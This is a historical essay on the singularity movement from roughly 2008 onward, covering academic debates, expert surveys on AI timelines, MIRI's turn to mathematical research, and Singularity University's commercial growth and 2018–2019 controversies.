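One subgroup dealt with the pace of AI, public concerns and control. The panel as a whole was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested that researchers explain to the public why these outcomes were unlikely and draw attention to more immediate problems.

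Horvitz and Selman refer to the "rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but don't give it. They also report that some panelists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds. The two recommendations are hard to reconcile, because if the idea was too vague to study, nobody had good reason to be very confident that it wouldn't happen.

In the panel's interim report, Horvitz and Selman contrast Kurzweil's utopia with fears about "the rise of intelligent machines", which they attribute to popular novels and films. They don't mention Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute. By then Yudkowsky had argued for years that a robot rebellion was the wrong thing to worry about and that a machine could do enormous harm while pursuing a harmless-looking goal. The panel may have discussed this argument, but the interim report doesn't answer it.

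Even so, the panelists agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to minimise unexpected outcomes. This was one of the Institute's main concerns, and a researcher could work on it without believing in a singularity.

The other two subgroups considered nearer problems:

- Shorter-term challenges. They recommended research on using AI to protect privacy, on helping people and machines work together, and on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. They also worried that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about people over a long period and then acted against them in secret. They knew of no such case, but wanted work on defences to start before there was one.
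- Ethical and legal issues. They discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, for example in medicine or in choosing military targets. They also asked what might happen when machines appear to care about people but have no feelings.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the panel saw "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings about risk came from outside AI, and the researchers found them too alarmist. Selman says that within five years a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. The movement's arguments had been available the whole time, so laboratory progress seems to have persuaded these researchers more than the arguments did. The panel later became the model for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence,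 a longer project on AI's effects on society.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but thought it would be "a very long time coming", in a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces. They published their article in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, in the week of the New York Singularity Summit, as Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* points out. Their target was Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out the argument in steps, the main ones being:

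1. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware.
2. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. To understand the brain well enough by 2045, they would need a massive acceleration of scientific progress.

Allen and Greaves thought such an acceleration was unlikely because of what they called the "complexity brake". Their main evidence, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find between its parts, so understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

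Such a brake could offset exponential growth. Suppose, for example, that researchers' tools become twice as powerful every year, and that each new insight takes twice as much work as the one before. In the first year they have one unit of power and need one unit of work, and in the second they have two and need two. After ten years their tools are a thousand times more powerful, but they still make only one discovery a year. If each insight takes only 10% more work than the last, they eventually make about seven a year, but the rate is still steady. Discoveries keep accelerating only if the difficulty rises more slowly than by a fixed percentage per insight.

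Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns applies to the tools in this example. His appeal to the rapid growth of brain data doesn't answer the complexity brake argument, because Allen and Greaves argued that better data reveals more that needs explaining. They had evidence that the work was getting harder but no measurement of how quickly, so they couldn't show that the brake was strong enough to rule out a singularity by 2045.

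Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can use scans to simulate systems they don't understand. He is right in principle, since a sufficiently exact copy of a brain should work for the same reasons as the original, whatever those reasons are. But someone has to decide how exact the copy must be. A scan that records only which neurons connect to which is much easier than one that also records chemical changes inside each neuron. Deciding which scan is needed requires at least some of the understanding that Cannon hoped to do without.

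The remaining route is to create intelligence from scratch. Allen had given the example of a program that couldn't infer that a tightrope walker would have excellent balance. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule* objected that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence, and suspected that strong AI would not be far off once a program could make such inferences. This now looks like the best of the objections. Language models later made such inferences easily after learning from enormous amounts of text, without anyone first working out how the brain does it. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience, but their conclusion also required the other two routes to fail.

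### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, was more sympathetic. He observed that academics had largely ignored the singularity since Good's article, leaving the discussion to internet forums, popular books and workshops. In *The Singularity* (2010), published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers tried to turn Good's paragraph into an argument that philosophers could examine premise by premise.

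He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
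4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or years. The argument is much more cautious than Kurzweil's, and it would still hold even if Allen and Greaves were right about 2045.

Chalmers calls the first premise the equivalence premise. Brooks's point that people are machines supports it, as long as engineers can eventually build whatever evolution built.

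The second is the extension premise, and its truth may depend on how people built the AI. If they designed it, they could presumably improve the design, but if they copied a brain without understanding it, as Cannon suggested, they would have a mind as intelligent as the original and wouldn't know how to make a better one. They could run the copy on a faster computer, but a person who thinks the same thoughts ten times faster isn't obviously ten times more intelligent.

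The third, the amplification premise, repeats this step. As the philosopher Prinz (2013) summarises it, if there is intelligence of any degree *n*, then for the same reasons there will eventually be intelligence of degree *n* + 1. This is a valid way to reach ever higher degrees, but reaching AI++ also requires the degrees to be far enough apart. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 74th is more than a thousand times as intelligent as the first, and the series reaches AI++. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence still rises forever but never gets more than about 21% above the starting point, so it never reaches AI++. The arithmetic also assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, which many psychologists would dispute.

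A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to design other intelligent systems. Prinz gives natural disasters and a lack of motivation as examples. Defenders of the argument can't blame a defeater every time superintelligence fails to arrive, because a defeater only stops people or machines from using an ability they have. If nobody can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that isn't a defeater, and the argument is wrong.

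Vinge had claimed that if the singularity could happen, it would, because competition would overcome any ban. Chalmers considers AI++ likely but not inevitable, and his qualification about motivation allows for people, or the machines themselves, to decide not to build it.

After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a transhumanist think tank, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. He called this "a pretty grave sin" in philosophy. The definitions in Chalmers's article answer part of the complaint, but they rank minds as more or less intelligent without explaining what intelligence is. A calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic, but nobody thinks that makes it AI+. A defender can restrict the argument to the ability to design machines, since this ability lets each machine design a better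 one. But then the argument leads only to machines that are extremely good at designing machines, and the defender needs a further reason to expect them to be extremely good at everything else.

The journal invited other scholars to comment and devoted two issues to the discussion. Prinz took "within centuries" to mean that superintelligence would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone alive at the time, unless people learned to live much longer. This seems to read too much into the article, since the phrase sets only a latest date and would also cover an arrival in forty years. Still, Prinz had noticed that a philosopher could defend the singularity without supporting the 2045 date, a point both sides could easily overlook.

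The symposium drew 26 contributions, a large response for a subject that academic philosophers had mostly ignored. Chalmers replied at length to those that dealt with his article in detail. Whether or not they agreed with him, the contributors had started to argue about particular premises and not only about the people who believed them.

### Singularity Hypotheses

*Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart for the academic publisher Springer, included both advocates and critics. The editors reprinted the AAAI panel's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), followed by comments.

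One commenter accepts much of what the panel wanted, and thinks that better software and hardware for collaboration, together with continued discussion of these issues, is the most important way to ensure a good outcome. But the commenter doesn't share the panel's doubts about the singularity. The commenter contrasts it with climate change, because talk about the singularity is only partly about avoiding disaster, and predicts that more and more people will work on it, "mostly for happy reasons", so no one needs to "cry in the wilderness" for help. This view conflicts with the Singularity Institute's as much as with the panel's. The Institute feared that many people would work cheerfully on AI and that almost none of them would work on making it safe.

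People in these debates often answered a different claim from the one their opponents had made. *The Singularity Overview and Framework*, a philosophy blog post from December 2012, suggested separating three claims. The explosion thesis is that machine intelligence will improve itself rapidly, the unfriendliness thesis is that the result will be bad for people, and the inevitability thesis is that nobody can prevent it. Most of the AAAI panel's scepticism concerned the explosion. People can think unfriendliness is worth studying without accepting the inevitability thesis, and studying it makes more sense if they can still change the outcome.

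### A study of past predictions

Critics and believers both made claims about when human-level AI would arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) asked whether anyone was good at predicting this. Two of Kaj Sotala's colleagues at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something near it.

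Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the middle, and if someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. Gaps of fifty years between the resulting dates were common, even among experts.

They then tested two popular explanations for the errors. One was the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, 12 (22%) placed AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before that death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen in this period, so there was little sign of the law. This is modest evidence in the movement's favour, since critics often suggested that fear of death determined its predicted dates for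 AI.

The other explanation was that people always predict AI will arrive in about twenty years. This had some support, since 34% of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. If a forecast is based on solid evidence for a particular date, the time remaining should shrink as the years pass. If people in different decades keep predicting the same wait, they probably have some other reason for choosing it. A date twenty years away is close enough to make their work seem important and far enough away that nobody will soon prove them wrong.

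The most quoted finding was that expert predictions looked almost identical to those of non-experts. It turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts at all. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" as opposed to, for example, a model or a philosophical argument. Someone had apparently read it as a list of experts. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong prepared a new comparison:

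| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although some contain very few predictions. People who were trying to build general intelligence expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, and their dates were close to those of the futurists. The table can't show whether they knew more about their own subject or whether people who expect quick success are more likely to choose it.

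The paper's other argument, which doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, starts from psychologists' finding that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and learn quickly whether they were right. Nobody had ever built a human-level AI, so nobody predicting one had received any feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between "grind" and "insight". People can predict grind fairly well, because it needs only enough work and money. Moore's law may be the best example, since it averages the efforts of many engineers. Insight is much harder to predict, and mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Many forecasters went straight from faster computers to human-level AI without showing, as they needed to, that no new insight was necessary.

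All this weakened the case for Kurzweil's precise dates more than the case for safety research. It weakened confident dismissals as much as it did his dates, because someone who says AI is certainly a century away has had no more feedback on that prediction than someone who says 2029.

### Asking the experts

Vincent Müller, a philosopher, and Bostrom surveyed experts between November 2012 and May 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They were careful not to claim that the experts' beliefs were right. They avoided the word "singularity" and asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming that no major disaster interrupted science.

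They wrote to four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, who were often critical of large claims; participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), most of whom were committed to building it; members of the Greek association for AI; and the hundred most cited living AI authors.

| Group | Responses | Median year, 50% chance | Median year, 90% chance | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years afterwards (median) | Chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome (mean) |
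|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 19% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 75% | 31% |

The combined median of 2040 is a little misleading. The AGI groups supplied 72 of the 170 responses and also had a median of 2040, while the other groups gave 2048 or 2050. These figures also leave out people who answered "never", who were 4% for the 50% question and 16.5% for the 90% question. Still, the most cited authors took human-level AI seriously. Their median for an even chance was only five years after Kurzweil's singularity, although it referred to machines that could do most jobs, which is less extreme than what he expected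 in 2045.

Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, and the groups gave similar answers with one exception. Whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, was chosen by 46% of the AGI respondents, who could pick several approaches, but by none of the most cited authors. The most cited authors apparently reached dates close to Kurzweil's without relying on this kind of brain copying.

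The survey's greatest weakness was that most people didn't reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to fill in a "biased questionnaire". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". If many others stayed silent for the same reason, the true medians would be later. Müller and Bostrom chose 28 people who had not replied and pressed them to answer, but only three did. None of the three expected AI especially late, but three people are too few to show what the others who didn't reply thought.

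Answers seem to depend heavily on who is polled and what they are asked. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and 41% were "never". Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a harder standard than carrying out most human professions, so the difference between this poll and Müller and Bostrom's doesn't show that opinion changed that much in six years. According to AI Impacts, the median answer to a question much like Müller and Bostrom's in a 2016 survey was 2057, later than in previous surveys.

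Müller and Bostrom also asked about an intelligence explosion, without using the term. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years of reaching the human level, and a 75% chance that they would within thirty years. Most therefore expected superintelligence but doubted that it would follow human-level AI within weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky had told designers to prepare for.

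The most cited authors were more optimistic about safety than either conference group, but they still gave an average chance of 8% to an "extremely bad" outcome, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe. That average could mean that nearly all 29 respondents saw a small risk, or that two or three were almost certain of disaster while the rest saw no danger. Researchers had disagreed about this long before the movement existed. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, about half of those who answered a question on the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs called it "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

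## The two institutions part, 2012 to 2019

Müller and Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in their survey, and the Singularity Institute gave up the word while they were still collecting answers. On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Institute's brand, the Singularity Summit and the web address singularity.org. It did not give a price. The Institute agreed to change its name and to help produce the Summit in some later years.

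### The sale of a name

The school planned to expand the Summit to cover the subjects it already taught, so AI and robotics would become one of eight tracks, alongside energy, medicine, design and others. The purchase also gave the school sole use of a name that the two organisations had shared since 2008.

The Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said in the announcement that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the Institute began studying self-improving AI. The Institute wanted money for research. In its *December 2012 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser described its first twelve years as mostly movement-building and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He thought the community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, if the Institute could afford to hire them. Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for a "Friendly AI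 team", kept separate from the money for daily expenses. The Institute's courses in clear thinking had already moved to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality.

On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The official reason was to avoid confusion with the school, but MIRI (2013) also reported market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI therefore chose a generic name. Some readers suspected that it also wanted to escape the old name's reputation, and the researchers' comments suggest they were at least partly right.

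Diamandis's school now owned the word "singularity", although he had said that the school was not predicting one. The people who did expect a singularity had to call themselves something else.

### From movement to mathematics

In April 2013, MIRI explained why it would do less public outreach and concentrate instead on the mathematics of Friendly AI (MIRI 2013). It said that it was no longer clear more outreach would achieve much, and that institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige MIRI could not match.

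MIRI divided the open problems of Friendly AI into two kinds. Some, such as how to extrapolate human values, were still too confusing to state precisely, and MIRI called these philosophy problems. Others were precise enough to be mathematics, and a mathematician could work on them without believing anything in particular about when AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be. MIRI had some evidence that such problems would attract people, because Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearance on MIRI's blog.

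This was a sensible response to critics, who had mostly attacked the forecasts over the previous few years, because a theorem doesn't depend on a forecast. The main objection to MIRI's new work became that a theorem could be correct and interesting without making any machine safer.

Its best-known problem grew out of Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that a machine with good goals will choose to keep them. Making this exact turned out to be hard. Suppose a machine acts only when it can prove, in some formal system *T*, that the action is safe:

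1. The machine wants to build a better successor that follows the same rule.
2. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe.
3. If the successor also reasons in *T*, the machine has to prove in *T* that *T*'s own proofs can be trusted.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules this out.

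If □*P* means "*T* proves *P*", then □*P* → *P* means that if *T* proves *P*, *P* is true. The theorem is that *T* can prove □*P* → *P* only if it can also prove *P*. If *T* could prove □*P* → *P* for every *P*, it would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The machine could prove that its successor's system is sound if it reasoned in a stronger system itself. But the successor would then have to give its own successor a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. MIRI called this the "Löbian obstacle". It is a real difficulty for machines that rely only on proofs, but people routinely trust colleagues and their own future selves without proving anything about them, so the obstacle may show only that the demand for proof is too strict.

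One way to relax the demand came from an experiment in November 2012, when Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barasz spent a week on a related problem. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent formal language of any richness can't define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence meaning "this sentence is not true". The four looked at what happens if the system assigns probabilities to sentences instead. They required that if the probability of a sentence φ lies strictly between *a* and *b*, the system is certain that it does:

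if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1

Suppose a sentence *G* means "the probability of *G* is less than 1". If its probability were less than 1, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and so to *G*, which is a contradiction. The probability of *G* must therefore be 1. The system then assigns probability 1 to the false claim that *G*'s probability is less than 1, but also to the true claims that it is more than 0.99, more than 0.999, and so on. Its estimates of its own probabilities are correct to any precision short of perfect, and this tiny error is enough to avoid the paradox.

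Löb's theorem could also be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Patrick LaVictoire and others studied players that are programs able to read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both then cooperate, even though the rule looks circular. The programs can prove that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

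According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, five workshops that year drew 35 researchers. Fifteen of them had doctorates, but only three held a university post of assistant professor or higher. MIRI also reported publishing about as much on Friendly AI that year as in all its earlier years together, but its earlier public work had consisted largely of a few non-technical pieces by Yudkowsky. At the end of the year, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time staff.

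Muehlhauser, who wrote the review, said that the workshops had led to less independent research than he had hoped, and that the researchers MIRI most wanted often complained that its work was not formal or clear enough. He had also found earlier academic work related to every problem Yudkowsky had described. This encouraged him because it meant MIRI's problems could fit into ordinary academic fields, but it also meant MIRI had been more isolated from those fields than it needed to be.

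Interested academics wanted to know what they and their students could do. MIRI promised them a technical agenda in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), along with more research, more researchers and more fundraising. The resulting programme, Agent Foundations, dealt with questions such as how a machine should reason about logical statements that would take too long to prove.

### An outside review

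In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which recommends large charitable grants, tried to assess the quality of this research. MIRI chose five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, took part in the review, along with seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside Open Philanthropy. Another staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

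Most of the reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. The exception was one paper that its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Overall, the advisers compared the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. This second criticism is the more damaging because deep learning has since produced the leading AI systems.

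MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had far more time for discussion, whether or not its research had made real progress. If so, the review was weak evidence either way. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these subjects longest, was also the most optimistic, which gives MIRI's explanation some support. But he had also worked with MIRI, so he may have been sympathetic for other reasons.

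Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year but, despite "strong reservations", recommended a single grant of $500,000. It recommended the grant partly to recognize MIRI's past work, because it thought MIRI had been among the first to describe in detail the problem of giving a machine the right values, when very few others paid attention to it. But it thought MIRI's way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being linked with MIRI if they worked on it. By then MIRI was spending about $2 million a year and had just begun a second agenda based on machine learning.

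### A school becomes a company

The school was becoming a business as the Institute became a research group. In July 2012 Higher Ed Dive, an education news site, reported that the school might become a for-profit by the end of the year. A spokesman said its leaders had not yet decided, but California's records already listed a corporation called Singularity Education Group. In 2013 this company took over the name Singularity University.

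According to the Kurzweil Library's *Singularity University plans massive upgrade* (2012), the university's leaders wanted to draw people in with a large website and a series of conferences, then offer more classes, and finally provide laboratories for start-ups and company teams. They also wanted a strong network of former students. Buying the Summit fitted this plan well. The leaders also hoped to influence elected officials. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the company later had four super PACs, American political committees that can raise unlimited money as long as they spend it independently of candidates. One was called "10^9+", after the school's billion-person goal.

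The new company was a benefit corporation, a legal form that California had just created. Governor Jerry Brown signed the law on 9 October 2011, and it took effect on 1 January 2012, according to Gibson Dunn's *California Adopts Two New Corporate Forms to Advance Social Benefits* (2011). Directors of an ordinary corporation owe their duty mainly to the shareholders. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Benefit Corporations and Flexible Purpose Corporations in California* (2019) explains that directors of a benefit corporation must also consider how their actions affect employees, consumers and the environment.

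People often confuse this with being a "B Corp", which is a private certificate. A non-profit called B Lab owns the mark and licenses it to companies, as B Lab's *Certification Notice* (2024) describes. The two differ in most of the ways that matter:

| | Benefit corporation | Certified B Corporation |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | A legal form | A licensed trademark |
| Who creates it | A state legislature | B Lab |
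| What it demands | Directors must consider social and environmental effects | At least 80 points in B Lab's assessment, repeated every three years |

A company can hold B Lab's certificate without being a benefit corporation, or be a benefit corporation without the certificate. The consultancy Purpose (2015) was certified for about three years before it became a public benefit corporation in Delaware. Singularity University blurs the distinction on a help page, where it calls itself a "certified California Benefit Corporation", combining B Lab's word "certified" with the state's legal term. The phrase does not show that the company ever passed B Lab's assessment.

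The legal form was also less strict than it may sound. A benefit corporation's directors have to consider the public good, but they can still choose the more profitable option. For instance, they could consider keeping a summer course free and then decide to charge for it.

### Selling the future

The company grew mainly by selling to people and firms that could pay. By 2019 a week of executive education at its campus cost $14,500, about a fifth more than the top price in December 2012. It expanded its conferences and sold "country partners", in effect franchisees, the right to run its programmes in places such as Brazil and Australia. In 2018 it raised $32 million from investors, about sixteen times what MIRI spent in 2016. Boeing helped lead the round.

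The summer course became free to students for a time, and Google supported it as part of a grant to the school of $1.5 million a year. The whole grant would come to $18,750 per student for a class of 80, the size of the 2010 class. Singularity University would have to sell about 104 places on its week-long executive course to take in $1.5 million.

The best argument for the company's commercial side is that a hundred paying executives are unlikely to leave all at once, whereas a course that depends on one sponsor can disappear when the sponsor loses interest. Rob Nail, the chief executive, said in 2018 that the company's highest priorities were its mission and its impact, "in addition to building a sustainable organization". But some of those teaching there had begun to doubt that the company would use its income to support the mission, and in 2018 faculty members reported frustration with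 its focus on profit.

Nikola Danaylov, who runs a blog and podcast about the singularity under the name Socrates, had made a broader version of this complaint three years earlier, at a meetup organised by the school's Dutch branch. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Socrates, 2015), he states that the school "is not about the singularity and is not even a university". Danaylov acknowledged that Ismail had often said much the same thing. But he argued that an organisation that had Kurzweil as chancellor and gave every student a copy of *The Singularity Is Near* ought to explain why the singularity was not its subject.

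Danaylov's main argument was that the school did not follow its own teaching that digital products become cheap and widely available. He summed up its business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance". According to Danaylov, the school had hundreds of recorded lectures but would not publish them because some teachers feared that nobody would then pay to attend. MIT and Stanford, by contrast, gave away many of their courses.

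The comparison with MIT is a little unfair. MIT can publish its lectures because students mainly pay for a degree and for time with its teachers, and Singularity University had no degree to sell. But if executives were paying for contacts and discussion, as many probably were, free lectures would have cost the school little and might even have advertised it. Danaylov's suggestion that the school was preparing to sell itself, most likely to Google, is less convincing, because within two years Google was giving it less money.

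Nail called Danaylov about a day and a half after the article appeared. According to Danaylov, Nail told him some of his points were good and some were bad, without saying which. Danaylov offered to correct any mistakes the company could show him, but did not change his argument.

### The billion people

Danaylov also judged the school by its billion-person goal. He thought it should have reached 125 to 250 million people after seven years. He didn't explain how he got these figures, but they are consistent with a total that doubles every year and reaches a billion in year ten, which would be 125 million after seven years and 250 million after eight. He could not name one grand challenge on which the school had made a measurable difference.

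The school originally set each team the goal of a project that could help a billion people, which a project could meet without ever helping that many. By the time the Center for Public Integrity described the company, the aim was to give students the "tools, knowledge, skills and mindset" for an impact on that scale. A school can meet that aim by teaching well, even if its students never help anybody. Danaylov's test is stricter but closer to what most people would understand by the promise.

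Three of the best-known start-ups to come out of the summer course show what did happen:

- Getaround, from the 2009 class, became a real car-sharing business and expanded from American cities into Europe. It suited rapid growth better than most of the projects, because it used cars that people already owned. Its customers were mostly city drivers in rich countries.
- Matternet's small aircraft did fly, but its first regular work included carrying medical samples between hospitals in Switzerland and the United States, which have plenty of roads, unlike the places it had meant to serve.
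- Made In Space, from the 2010 class, built a 3D printer that worked on the International Space Station in 2014. This was an impressive piece of engineering, and its main customers were space agencies.

These are good results for a ten-week course, but none of the three start-ups came anywhere near reaching a billion people by 2019, when the first class's ten years ran out. Two of them also shifted toward richer customers, as start-ups that need income tend to do. Hospitals and space agencies can pay for new, expensive machines that villages without roads usually can't afford. Danaylov had complained that the school's only way to change the world was to found a company and sell something, and pointed out that Wikipedia would have failed by that standard.

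It is also hard to know how much credit the school deserves. Some of its business-minded students would surely have started companies anyway, so a count of start-ups alone can't separate good teaching from good selection. The school could have compared its students with applicants it had narrowly turned down. In June 2021 the company set itself the same target again, "over the next five years", according to Singularity University (2021).

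### The Businessweek investigation

On 15 February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published a long investigation of the school. The most serious allegation came from a former student, who said a teacher had assaulted her in 2013. The magazine also reported allegations of discrimination and of financial wrongdoing by executives. Bloomberg still described all three as allegations or accusations when it returned to the subject in 2019.

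Nail published his answer two days later. Nail (2018), in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article*, objected to three points in particular:

| What the magazine reported or implied | What Nail replied |
|---|---|
| The school had lost its funding from Google. | Google reduced its funding for the summer course because the company had chosen to redesign it. Google still supported another programme for start-ups and might reconsider the course when it relaunched. |
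| The company dismissed 14 staff because of Google's decision. | The company had decided to postpone the course months before Google's decision, and these staff no longer had work to do. |
| The school had treated some people improperly while they were there or when they left. | The company does not tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices "consistent and compliant". |

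Nail accepted that the course had lost funding from Google and that 14 people had lost their jobs, but he denied that the lost funding had caused the job losses. His order of events is plausible, because a sponsor has little reason to pay for a course that isn't running. He offered no dates or documents, though, and Bloomberg still reported in 2019 that Google had ended its support for a key programme in 2017.

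His reply on the treatment of people was less complete. He did not discuss the assault allegation or any other individual case. An audit of employment practices can show whether a company follows its own rules on hiring, pay and dismissal, but it can't establish what happened between a teacher and a student.

Nail also said that many of the accusations concerned a "predecessor organization" and people who no longer worked there. The distinction may matter legally, since the non-profit and the company were separate bodies. It is less persuasive as a defence of the management, because the school kept its name, founders and chief executive through the change. Nail was already chief executive when the school bought the Summit in December 2012.

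### The cuts of 2019

The new investment settled the company's problems only briefly. In 2019 the company bought Futurism, a technology news site, and moved its headquarters from the NASA research park to Santa Clara. Later that year Erik Anderson, the executive chairman, told the faculty by e-mail that Nail was leaving after eight years to pursue other opportunities and that the company would cut jobs.

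The company would not say how many jobs it was cutting. An unnamed person familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the number was about 60, and that many of those affected heard the news while working at a University summit in Athens. A spokesman said the company had announced the cuts in line with American labour law, which requires 60 days' notice from firms with more than 100 employees.

Many former students credited the company with teaching them about new technology and helping them think more ambitiously, while others called its programmes over-hyped and its culture toxic. The old summer course had become the Global Startup Program, which cost $30,000 and consisted of two three-week stays and a year of online networking. Kurzweil and Diamandis said through Anderson that they were more dedicated to the company than ever. Anderson planned to bring in income by signing up more individual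 and corporate members.

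## The movement as an object of study, 2008 to 2026

By the time Singularity University cut its staff in 2019, other writers had spent a decade studying the people who believed in the singularity rather than the forecast itself. They wanted to know why the idea appealed to so many clever people and what it led those people to do. Early critics mostly compared the movement to a religion. Later critics worried more about its politics, and two claimed that its ideas descended from eugenics.

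### The rapture for nerds

The best-known version of the religious comparison comes from John Horgan's essay for IEEE Spectrum's 2008 report. IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* quotes his conclusion that the singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and "a kind of rapture for nerds". Some evangelical Christians believe that in the rapture Christ will lift the faithful into heaven and leave everyone else behind. Another article in the same report, *Waiting for the Rapture*, gives "the rapture of the geeks" as an existing nickname, so the joke was already in circulation.

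Horgan also argued on scientific grounds that to copy a mind into a computer, researchers would have to crack the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes perception, memory and thought. He called this by far the hardest problem in science, though he accepted that solving it could make uploading possible. He also suspected that each person's mind is irreducible, and so exceedingly difficult to transfer to another medium. If he was right, people who hope to be uploaded will probably be disappointed, but Good's intelligence explosion doesn't depend on uploading.

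*Waiting for the Rapture* adds that people in every age and culture have wanted to escape death. Every earlier promise of escape has failed, which is some reason to expect the next one to fail too. That reason isn't decisive, because people also dreamed of flying for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

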